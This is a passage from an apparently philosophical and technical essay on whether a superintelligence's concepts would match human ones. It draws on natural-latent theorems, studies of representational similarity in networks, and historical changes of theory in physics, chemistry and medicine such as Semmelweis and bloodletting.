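An agent can also meet its goals without knowing what causes what. If the state includes the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, the agent can plan perfectly using probabilities for the two together, without knowing which drives the other. Those probabilities are no longer enough if somebody installs a faulty barometer. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already shown that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A superintelligence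 that transformed its surroundings would need that extra knowledge, which is some reason to expect that it would have it.

### Concepts that any good explanation must contain

Wentworth and Lorell study concepts directly. In their setup, two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, and Bob's may be nothing like Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

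Their answer depends on two properties, which a gas illustrates well. Take a sealed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. A latent variable *mediates* between the regions if, once someone knows its value, the state of one region gives no further information about the other. Temperature does this, because chaotic motion wipes out any other connection between molecules that far apart. A latent variable is *redundant* if one can work it out from either region alone. Temperature has this property too, since a measurement in either region gives nearly the same answer. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. (Some critics doubt that even temperature is independent of the observer.)

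A variable can have one property without the other. A complete list of the molecules in the first region mediates trivially, because it leaves nothing more to learn from that region, but it is not redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second region. A variable that records only whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant but does not mediate, because the exact temperature still links the two regions.

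The central theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that R equals some particular r given this value. Since Λ is a mediator, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given this value, so the probability that both equal r is p × p. But the two are always equal, so this probability is also p. Therefore p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. Knowing Λ thus leaves no uncertainty about R, so R is a function of Λ. In the gas example, any variable that fully explains the connection between the regions must determine the temperature, however strange the variable is otherwise.

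This settles Alice's question in one direction. If her latent variable is natural, then it is redundant, and Bob's mediates by assumption, so his determines hers. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each mediates trivially. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which means it is redundant. So Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. If it isn't, Bob's variable may still happen to determine hers, but some possible Bob has a good explanation that does not contain her concept.

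The guarantee that Bob's variable determines Alice's is useful if Alice is a person and Bob is a superintelligence, because Alice can check whether her concept is natural in her own model without looking inside Bob's. Bob's variable may contain much more than hers, and she may be unable to understand the rest. If both variables are natural, each determines the other.

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of *entropy*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant,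 because the second batch almost always has the same median as the first.

"Almost always" fails only when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the possible biases are doubtful, with about one bit of uncertainty in each case. This suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. The general theorem allows twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Carol can calculate the first batch's median exactly from the batch itself, so only one of the two errors is real, and a more careful proof lowers the bound to 0.058. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. Someone who thinks in terms of bias can therefore recover Carol's median almost perfectly, although nobody could recover the bias from the median.

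Two of the theorem's premises are strong. The learners must already agree about the observations, so the theorem does not cover observations that a superintelligence predicts better than we do. They must also divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. We usually divide the world by place and time. A learner that divided it by frequency of vibration might find different natural latents, and the theorem would not connect its concepts to ours.

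A natural latent also does not always exist. Suppose two doctors examine patients, half of whom are ill, and their verdicts agree 90% of the time, with disagreements equally common in both directions. Neither verdict determines the other, so only a constant can be inferred with certainty from either one alone, and a constant cannot explain why the verdicts usually agree. An approximation does little better. If we take the first doctor's verdict as the latent variable, the second doctor's verdict leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half the uncertainty of a coin toss.

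More evidence on each side often makes a variable a better natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell note that the bias of a die is a much better natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls than between single rolls. Similarly, either of two panels of 500 doctors could be used to estimate what share of the profession would call the patient ill, and that share would be close to a natural latent. But that share measures what doctors say, which may differ from whether the patient is ill. In the same way, adding more human judgements could make "what people call fair" a natural latent without making fairness itself one.

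The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the translation may be, so it does not rule out the very long translations that worried Wentworth. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments for expecting agreement in use as well, both plausible but unproven. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so there is reason to expect a predictor with an internal bottleneck to pass the natural latent through and drop the rest. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so it suits a system whose reasoning must still work when some of its inputs are lost.

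### Sorting information for later questions

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) approaches the problem by considering how information is stored. Ordinary compression packs data into as few bits as possible, but one may have to unpack all of it to answer a single question. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question needs only a few of them. *Condensation and relevance* calls this property local relevance. For example, if a hospital keeps a separate folder for each patient and each drug instead of compressing all its records into one file, a nurse can check a patient's allergies without unpacking everything else.

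According to *Elementary condensation*, Eisenstat's main claim is that a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it. A review called *Condensation* likens the theory's goals and methods to those of Wentworth's research. But Wentworth and Lorell take the parts of the world as given and look for a variable with two exact properties, though such a variable may not exist. Eisenstat instead starts with a set of possible questions and a cost for retrieving the answers, and looks for the best way to file the information.

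This makes the theory better suited to a whole world model, which has to answer many kinds of question. It also means the theory assumes that both learners have the same questions to answer, much as Richens and colleagues assumed a shared list of states. A nurse and an electrician would file the hospital's records differently because they need to look up different things, and both might do it well. The theory can reassure us about a superintelligence only if the questions the system needs to answer are reasonably close to ours.

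### Nearly the same predictions from different insides

Real networks never agree exactly, and near-agreement guarantees much less than exact agreement. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of networks that includes language models such as GPT-2 and ordinary image classifiers. Such a network turns each input x into a list of numbers f(x), called its *embedding*. It also has a list g(y) for each possible output y, and given x, it assigns y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

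When two of these networks make exactly the same predictions, their embeddings are the same up to multiplication by a fixed matrix. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, y and y₀, equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If two networks give the same ratios for enough different outputs, one can solve the resulting linear equations for this matrix. Quine's problem of different models making identical predictions therefore largely disappears for this family. The result depends on the networks' shared design and covers only their final layer. It also requires that the embeddings and the output lists each vary in every available dimension.

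Nielsen and colleagues proved that no similar result holds when predictions are close but not identical. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and is closely related to the score that training usually minimises. Suppose one network's embeddings form a cluster for each label, arranged in a circle, and a second network has the same clusters in a different order, with the label lists rearranged to match. Multiplying all the label lists by a large number makes both networks nearly certain of the same label for every input. The order of the clusters then affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels, which contribute almost nothing to the divergence.

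They built such pairs and lengthened the label lists from 3 labels to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a standard similarity score for the embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match, never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score while arranging their concepts in unrelated ways.

Ordinary training can produce something like this. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one version and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two had almost equal losses on new photographs, 1.18 and 1.19, but the similarity of their embeddings was only 0.55. This example is much milder than the theorem. The networks had to arrange ten classes in only two dimensions, and their predictions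 were not very close, with a divergence of about 1.1. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar embeddings than narrow ones, so the problem may shrink as networks grow.

These results do not contradict the theorem about natural latents, because the two papers consider different kinds of translation. Nielsen and colleagues call two embeddings similar only if a linear function nearly turns one into the other, while Wentworth and Lorell allow any function. A translation exists in the construction with the rearranged clusters, but it is not linear. An observer can also read the predicted label from either network. The order of the clusters does not carry over, but nobody has shown that this order is a natural latent, which would require it to be recoverable from separate parts of the data.

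These results still limit how much reassurance the natural-latent theorem can give. Li and colleagues use a stricter standard for translation, which typically allows only linear functions. By that standard, two systems could make almost identical predictions and still have no translation that a researcher could use. Nielsen and colleagues offer a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar embeddings. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as well as likely ones. But for a network with 1,000 dimensions, the guarantee is meaningful only if the distance is below 0.0005, and their networks trained on CIFAR-10 were too far apart for it to apply.

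The order of the clusters could matter a good deal when a network is given a new kind of input. A network that places trucks next to horses may well respond differently to a picture of a horse-drawn cart than one that places trucks next to ships, even though their scores on familiar photographs barely differed.

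## What survived when physical theories were replaced

The theorems describe idealised learners, but physics and chemistry provide real cases in which one model replaced another, sometimes centuries later. Our models may one day compare to a superintelligence's as an old theory compares to its replacement, so these cases give some idea of which parts of our models would survive and which would mislead us.

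### Gravity from Newton to Einstein

Newton's theory of 1687 treats gravity as a force between any two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Astronomers used it to predict the positions of the planets. When Uranus deviated from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier used the theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place.

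Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory either. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Newton's theory accounts for 531 of these. Le Verrier tried to explain the rest as he had explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, by proposing an unseen planet. He placed this planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan does not exist.

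Einstein's general relativity (1915), which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, explained the missing 43 arcseconds. On each orbit, it adds an extra turn of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury, GM/c² is about 1.5 km and a(1 − e²) about 55 million km, so the extra turn is only about 0.1 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which brings the total to 43. The correction is even smaller for planets farther out.

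Satellite navigation shows a more practical failure. Newton assumed that time passes at the same rate everywhere, so an engineer who relied on his theory would not adjust a satellite's clock. According to relativity, the clock on a GPS satellite gains about 45 microseconds a day because gravity is weaker at that height, and loses about 7 because of its speed. The net gain is about 38 microseconds, in which light travels about 11 km, so after one day an uncorrected clock would make the measured distance to the satellite wrong by that much. Some people in the programme doubted the effect, and in 1977 engineers launched a test satellite with the correction switched off. Its clock gained time at a rate within about 1% of the prediction.

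Engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges, and the masses he assigned to bodies carried over into later theories almost unchanged. Physicists abandoned his ideas of a force acting instantly across empty space and of a universal time.

### Heat from caloric to molecular motion

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought of heat as *caloric*, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and cannot be created or destroyed. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, notes that they used it to explain many effects of heat, from its role in chemical reactions to its spread by conduction and radiation. The theory also correctly predicted the temperature of mixtures. When a kilogram of water at 80 degrees is mixed with a kilogram at 20, the theory says the cold water gains the caloric that the hot water loses, so the mixture settles at 50. Physicists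 now do the same calculation with energy in place of caloric.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory of heat to correct the speed of sound. Newton's formula gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the true speed is about 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, and that the warmer air pushes back harder. This multiplies the speed by the square root of about 1.4, which gives the right answer. He thought the compression released caloric that had been hidden in the air, but the correction does not depend on what heat is.

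Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of steam engines contained a lasting result and a serious error. He compared caloric (heat, conceived as a fluid) passing from a hot boiler to a cool condenser with water falling over a mill wheel, and concluded that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, which is still accepted. But he assumed that all the heat leaving the boiler reaches the condenser, when some of it is turned into work. A perfect engine working between 450 and 300 kelvin (177 and 27 °C) turns one third (1 − 300/450) of its heat into work. Anyone who relied on Carnot's theory when planning to warm a building with that engine's waste heat would have expected 50% more heat than arrived.

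Friction was harder for the caloric theory to explain. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt borer turning against a cannon had boiled water in two and a half hours, and that the supply of heat seemed inexhaustible. This does not fit easily with the idea that the metal contains a fixed stock of fluid, but it is easy to explain if heat is the motion of molecules, because the borer keeps them moving.

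### Burning from phlogiston to oxygen

Before Antoine Lavoisier, most chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called *phlogiston*. They thought metals lost it when they rusted and turned to powder, and got it back when smelters heated the powder with charcoal. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so they supposed it was rich in phlogiston. The theory gave a sensible account of why smelting works, and it could predict new results. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley suspected that the gas we call hydrogen was phlogiston. He heated lead oxide in it, expecting to get lead, and he did. The reaction also produces water, which he missed because he had collected the gas over water.

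The phlogiston theory could not explain changes in weight. It held that metals lose something when they turn to powder, so the powder should weigh less, but 100 g of tin becomes about 127 g of oxide. Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed flask and found that the total weight did not change until he opened it and air rushed in. The tin had combined with part of the air, a gas he later named oxygen.

We can often translate "loses phlogiston" as "combines with oxygen", but the word "phlogiston" has no single translation. In Priestley's experiment it meant hydrogen, and in charcoal it meant mostly carbon, so a modern chemist has to know which experiment an old text describes before translating it. Lavoisier's replacement theory also had errors. He listed caloric among the elements, and he chose the name oxygen, from the Greek for "acid-former", because he mistakenly thought every acid contained it,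 including hydrochloric acid.

### Light from Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field

In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as a wave in the *ether*, an elastic substance that supposedly filled all space. His formulas give the share of light that a surface reflects. For light falling straight onto glass from air, the share is

((n − 1) / (n + 1))²,

where n is the glass's refractive index. With n = 1.5, the glass reflects 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields, from the 1860s, gives exactly the same formulas, and lens designers still use them.

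Fresnel's theory also passed a test that many people expected it to fail. It implies that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot in the middle, and François Arago found the spot when he looked. Laudan quotes Maxwell's view that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

Belief in the ether led physicists to a wrong prediction about motion. If the ether filled space and the Earth moved through it at 30 km a second, light should take slightly different times to travel equal distances in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument that should have shown this difference as a shift of 0.4 of the width of one light band. They found less than a twentieth of that. Einstein's special relativity (1905) kept Maxwell's equations and did not require an ether.

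### The planets from Ptolemy to Kepler

Around the year 150, Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moves on a larger circle around the Earth. For some 1,400 years, astronomers used his system to set calendars, predict eclipses and cast horoscopes. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. His predictions were no more accurate overall, but his theory kept some of Ptolemy's numbers and gave them a new meaning. For Mars, the ratio of the larger circle to the smaller is 60 to 39.5, or 1.52. This ratio had no further meaning in Ptolemy's theory, but in Copernicus's it is Mars's distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's, and the modern figure is also 1.52.

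Copernicus disliked Ptolemy's *equant*, an off-centre point from which a planet's circular motion appears to have constant speed, and replaced it with extra circles that produce almost the same motion. Laudan counts the equant among the mechanisms that Copernican astronomy failed to keep, but Johannes Kepler's later work explains why it had been useful. Kepler's best circular orbit for Mars differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width, so he replaced the circle with an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus. The equant had been a good approximation to Mars's real motion because, seen from the other, empty focus, Mars moves at a nearly constant angular speed. Its direction from there is never more than about 7.5 arcminutes from where constant speed would put it.

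Ptolemy's system worked for directions in the sky, which astronomers could measure well, but it could be badly wrong about distances. In his theory, the Moon's distance varies between about 33 and 64 times the Earth's radius. The Moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, but people can see with the naked eye that its width doesn't change that much.

| Change | Used to decide | What survived | What disappeared | Where relying on the old theory went wrong |
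|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton to Einstein | Where planets will be and where to seek new ones | Newton's law, for weak gravity and low speeds; masses | Instant force at a distance; universal time | Search for Vulcan; satellite clocks |
| Caloric to molecular motion | Temperatures of mixtures; efficiency of engines | The sums for mixtures; Carnot's limit | A fluid that nobody can create or destroy | Waste heat from engines; friction |
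| Phlogiston to oxygen | How to get metal from ore | Burning, rusting and breathing as similar processes | A substance released in burning | Weights of products |
| Fresnel to Maxwell | How glass reflects and bends light | Fresnel's formulas, exactly | The elastic ether | Measuring the Earth's motion through space |
| Ptolemy to Kepler | Calendars, eclipses, horoscopes | Ratios of the circles; the equant, roughly | Circles around the Earth | Distances, especially the Moon's |

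### Success without survival

Laudan used cases like these against *convergent realism*, the view that theories in mature sciences are roughly true, that their main terms refer to real things, and that each new theory keeps the old one as a special case. He listed twelve once-successful theories, including those of caloric, phlogiston and the optical ether, whose central terms refer to nothing according to current science. He guessed that one could find half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose terms do refer. Theories about real things have also often been unsuccessful. Atoms exist, but most chemists abandoned the atomic theory of the eighteenth century because it predicted so little.

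The *pessimistic induction* is the inference from this record that today's successful theories will probably turn out false as well. It has statistical weaknesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows how to count theories, so Laudan's ratio of six to one has no clear basis, and he did not choose his examples at random. In 2013 Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them and accepted 72%. That sample is weak evidence about the future, though, because scientists may later drop theories they accept today.

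Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories may mean only that true theories used to be rare. Suppose that every true theory is successful, that 5% of false theories are too, and that only one theory in 50 is true. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful, and 49 are false but successful. A successful theory therefore has only a 29% chance of being true, even though success is a good test of truth. If half of all theories were true, the chance would be 95%.

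Laudan's argument can also be used deductively, without counting past theories. Caloric theory made good predictions even though caloric does not exist, so good predictions don't guarantee that a theory's concepts match anything in the world. This matters more here than the ratio does, because a superintelligence might find that some of our most useful concepts refer to nothing.

### Finding the parts that did the work

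Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, but his calculation of the speed of sound relied instead on the assumption that compressed air warms up before its heat can escape. If the useful parts of old theories generally survived, we can expect the useful parts of ours to survive too.

Stanford (2003), a philosopher of science, argued that defences of this kind are only Pyrrhic victories. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he objected that we use today's theories to identify both what was true in an old theory and what made it work, so it is no surprise that the two coincide. Psillos answered that we can identify the sources of success independently of today's theories. Before Einstein had his own theory, he knew that Newton's law and the pull of the other planets explained 531 arcseconds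 of Mercury's motion, and he insisted that the new theory reproduce that law.

The Mercury example is convincing, but the ether is a harder case. Maxwell understood the theory of light as well as anyone of his time, and he still regarded the ether as one of its best-supported parts. If he could not predict that the ether would be dropped, we may be no better at predicting which of our concepts a superior theory would drop.

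Another defence is that the old words referred to something real after all. Hardin and Rosenberg (1982), in *In defense of convergent realism*, argued that a realist could choose a view of reference that allows this, or could accept that a theory may be roughly true even if its central terms refer to nothing. On the first approach, "ether" might have meant "whatever carries light", which turned out to be the electromagnetic field. The difficulty, as with translation that is too permissive, is that almost any failed term would then refer to something, as long as the events it was meant to explain have a cause.

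### Equations that outlast the things they describe

In 1900, Henri Poincaré argued that Fresnel's equations expressed real relations, and that these remained the same even though physicists had changed their minds about what stood in those relations. Fresnel described motion where Maxwell's followers described electric current. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 under the name *structural realism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes a passage in which he writes that more than successful predictions carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell, but less than the full theoretical mechanism.

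Fresnel's case is unusually tidy. His formulas survived exactly, whereas Newton's law survived only as an approximation, and the law that heat is conserved fails whenever an engine turns heat into work. Laudan adds that an old theory cannot be a special case of a new one if it contains quantities that the new one lacks. Ether theories had laws about how dense and compressible the ether is. Relativity gives no value for the density of something that does not exist, so no choice of speeds or distances will recover those laws. (How equations approach one another as speeds fall or distances grow is a separate mathematical question.)

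Realism about structure alone may also be too weak a claim about the world. In 1928 Max Newman pointed out that if we claim only that some unobserved things stand in relations with a certain pattern, our claim is true of almost any collection with enough members. For example, the claim that some relation puts ten unknown objects in order is true of any ten objects, because we can always list them. To make a more substantial claim, a structural realist must specify which relations are the real ones, and that brings back some of the concepts structural realism was supposed to avoid.

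Equations may also survive because physicists have good reason to reuse mathematics that works and that they already know. Stemeroff (2022) repeats a warning from Psillos that, unless shared structure shows that two theories represent the same reality, one could call its survival "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". A superintelligence might likewise reuse our equations because they give answers with little computation, but it might also have methods of its own that need even less.

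An equation that survives a change of theory is evidence that the old and new theories agree in their predictions. A follower of Fresnel and a modern physicist would both expect the glass to reflect 4% of the light, but the first would explain this by vibrations in a solid and the second by fields. The shared formula lets them partly translate between their theories, but they do not think in the same concepts.

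### What happened to "mass"

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that a change of theory can alter the meaning of a word that physicists keep using. They called this *incommensurability*, meaning that the two theories can't both be translated into a common language without loss. Their best-known example is "mass". In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, the total mass never changes, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

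Newton's concept of mass combined three properties: it was the same for every observer, it added up across the parts of an object, and its total never changed. No single quantity in relativity has all three, and two different quantities each keep some of them. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer but does not add up. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less rest mass than the two protons and two neutrons that compose it, and the difference leaves as energy when they combine. *Relativistic mass*, which is rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²) for an object moving at speed v, adds up for particles that are not interacting, and its total never changes, but its value depends on the observer.

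At everyday speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. Even at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 km a second, they differ by only five parts in a billion. A physicist can therefore translate Newton's "mass" as either one and get the same answer to any question about a bridge or a cannonball. Feyerabend and Kuhn were right that no exact word-for-word translation exists, but physicists who learn both theories move between them without much trouble. The translation is short and comes with a list of conditions under which it works. A nuclear reactor designer who ignored those conditions would conclude that the reactor could release no more energy than an ordinary fire.

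If our concept of a person or of consent turned out to resemble Newton's concept of mass, a superintelligence might have two or more concepts where we have one. Ours would be a good guide in familiar cases. In unfamiliar ones, the system would have to choose which of its concepts to apply, and our usage would not determine which one.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

Stanford's book also raised what he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported roughly as well as the theories they accepted. Later scientists thought of these alternatives and often adopted them. Stanford concludes that similar alternatives to our own theories probably exist now. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes the claim as limited to the most fundamental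 areas of science, so it does not imply that we will soon discover that livers or volcanoes don't exist.

Chakravartty (2008) replied that a successful answer to the pessimistic induction would also defuse this argument. If the parts of a theory that account for its success usually survive, then theories we have not thought of will share those parts with ours and won't be so radically different. This seems right as a defence of scientific progress, but it gives less reason to expect a superintelligence to agree with us. Stanford attributes past failures to the limited imagination of human theorists. A system that could search through far more theories than people can would be more likely to find the ones we missed, and its forecasts need not then merge with ours.

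In *How the growth of science ends theory change* (2011), Ludwig Fahrbach doubts that the failures of past theories tell us much about present ones. He observes that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and claims that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable since then. His examples include the atomic theory of matter, evolution, and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease. Laudan's examples all come from a period when scientists had done only a small fraction of the work they have done since.

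K. Brad Wray answered in 2013 that earlier generations could have argued the same way. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, then at any date 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of all work so far has taken place in the previous 60 years. A physicist in 1890 could have calculated the same share, noted the success of the ether theory, and concluded that it would not be replaced.

Fahrbach's defenders can reply that science in 1890 was much further from the truth than it is today, and that the evidence for atoms differs in kind, not just in amount, from the evidence for the ether. In a later preprint, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that the best current theories have had far more predictive success than any theory that scientists later rejected. This is plausible for the claims that matter consists of atoms and that microbes cause disease, which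 many independent methods confirm. It is less reassuring about fundamental physics, which Fahrbach himself says needs special treatment.

Physical theories may have stopped changing because they are nearly right, or because human scientists have become less able to find better ones. Florian Müller noted that basic results usually take much less work to establish than advances in a mature field. Decades without a revolution are therefore weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would find than about what people will find.

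### What a better predictor would keep

We can't use these cases to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to share our concepts. Philosophers picked them after the outcomes were known, usually because they were dramatic or because part of the old theory had survived neatly. Some of the agreement between old and new theories is also guaranteed, since two theories that both predict eclipses correctly must agree on those predictions.

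The history shows that translations between old and new theories can be short, though logic does not guarantee this. A student can derive Newton's law from Einstein's theory in a few pages, and can turn a caloric calculation into an energy calculation by changing one word. But the people who made the new theories had learned the old ones, and they had to persuade colleagues who had learned them too. Einstein aimed from the start to recover Newton's law. A system that learned about gravity without any human physics might predict orbits just as well without containing anything from which a person could recover that law so easily.

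The human origin of these theories can't explain everything that survived, however. Laudan found little sign that scientists generally require new theories to keep the old mechanisms. As far as he knew, nobody criticised the wave theory of light for abandoning the earlier theory's particles. Nobody asked Kepler to preserve the equant either, yet it was close to the truth because Mars moves almost as Ptolemy supposed. In such cases the older model's success seems to have survived because of how the world is, and it would survive in a machine's model for the same reason.

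The things that people used these theories to make decisions about also survived. Scientists still recognize Mars, steam engines, lead and glass lenses, and most of what they discarded had been introduced to explain such things. This is encouraging for anyone who cares more about everyday objects than about quantum fields. But concepts in physics and chemistry depend less on the people who use them than concepts in other sciences do. Medicine and law, for example, have changed what counts as a disease or a crime much more often.

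The old theories failed mainly where nobody had yet tested them well, and their past success gave little warning of the failures. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted it would be using Newton's theory. In 1859, he used the same theory and method to propose a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A superintelligence could have told him that this planet did not exist, but Newton's theory would have given him no good reason to believe it.

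## Changes of concept in medicine, law, childhood and across cultures

Doctors and judges use concepts such as illness, death and guilt to decide what happens to people. A superintelligence acting on our behalf would have to share these concepts or translate them well.

### Childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics that took turns admitting women, usually a day at a time. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant doctor in the first clinic, gives the death rates in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861, excerpted in translation in 2008). From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of the mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 3.9% in the second.

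Doctors of the time blamed the disease on bad air (*miasma*), or on conditions in the atmosphere, the earth and the heavens, as Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) explain in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*. Neither theory explained why two clinics in the same hospital differed so much. In desperation, Semmelweis had women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides because women in the second clinic did.

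In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying particles from corpses to the labour ward on their hands, and in mid-May he made them wash in a chlorine solution. The first clinic's death rate fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.27% in 1848, the first full year of washing, when the second clinic's rate was 1.33%.

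Stang and colleagues found a similar fall in the monthly records, from a death rate of 11.3% before the washing to 2.0% after it. Another change of staff supports Semmelweis's explanation. For five months before the washing began, a colleague who rarely performed autopsies took his place, and the rate dropped to 4.9%. It rose to 18.3% in April 1847, Semmelweis's first full month back. The records are flawed because the hospital sometimes moved dying women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic. But these transfers could explain the low rate of 1848 only if the hospital had moved about 360 dying women, which is hard to believe.

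The new model reversed the advice to doctors. Under the old model, a conscientious obstetrician dissected women who had died to learn how to save others, and Semmelweis had dissected more than most. He wrote that only God knew how many patients had died early because of him. The median yearly death rate was 0.8% between 1784 and 1822, before the hospital took up research by dissection.

Semmelweis's own model was also wrong, and patients died as a result. He blamed the disease on decaying matter rather than on living organisms that multiply. He therefore assumed that hands that were clean on entering the labour room would stay clean, and that soap was enough between patients. In October 1847, doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the womb, and 11 of the 12 women then in labour died. Semmelweis then extended the chlorine washing to such cases. Louis Pasteur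 grew the responsible bacterium from a patient's blood about 30 years later. A doctor who knew about bacteria in 1847 would have washed with chlorine between all patients from the start.

Most leading obstetricians did not accept Semmelweis's explanation. Stang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including his insulting letters and his long delay in publishing. Another reason they suggest is that he asked doctors to give up two established theories without being able to say what the particles were. A superintelligence could face the same difficulty if its advice were right but its reasons had no counterpart in our models.

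### Bloodletting

Ancient doctors bled patients to restore the balance among four bodily fluids, or *humours*. Doctors kept using the treatment after they had abandoned the theory. In early nineteenth-century Paris, François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and his followers put leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

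Pierre Louis, who doubted Broussais's theory, compared 77 pneumonia patients who had all been healthy before they fell ill. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an early review of his work, reports that 18 of the 41 patients first bled within four days died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd". It was weak evidence against bleeding, because the group bled on the first day included nearly twice as many people over fifty, and every patient lost blood at some point, so Louis had no untreated group. Patients bled early were also ill for about three fewer days. Louis concluded that bleeding had narrow uses and continued to recommend it for severe inflammation.

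Later counts did not all agree. *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853) reports that a Vienna hospital treated 750 pneumonia patients without bleeding between 1847 and 1850, and 69 of them (9%) died. But in Leipzig, Wunderlich's *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857) reports 3 deaths among 47 patients he bled and 13 among 76 who lost no blood. Doctors chose whom to bleed, and if they spared the weakest patients, bleeding would have looked safer than it was. *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (2021) found that 19.9% of bled patients died across several European hospitals of the period, compared with 12.8% of the others. Even so, *The 'bloody Moloch'* notes that a famous textbook still described bleeding as appropriate for pneumonia in 1942.

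The advice on autopsies and on bleeding eventually reversed, but the goal did not change. A believer in humours, a follower of Broussais and a modern doctor would disagree about what pneumonia is, but all three could tell whether the patient had recovered. None of their theories had introduced the idea of recovery, so the idea did not disappear when a theory failed. A superintelligence might overturn much of today's medicine in the same way, and patients should want it to. Its predictions would differ from ours, but it could still represent what our treatments were for.

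### Death after the ventilator

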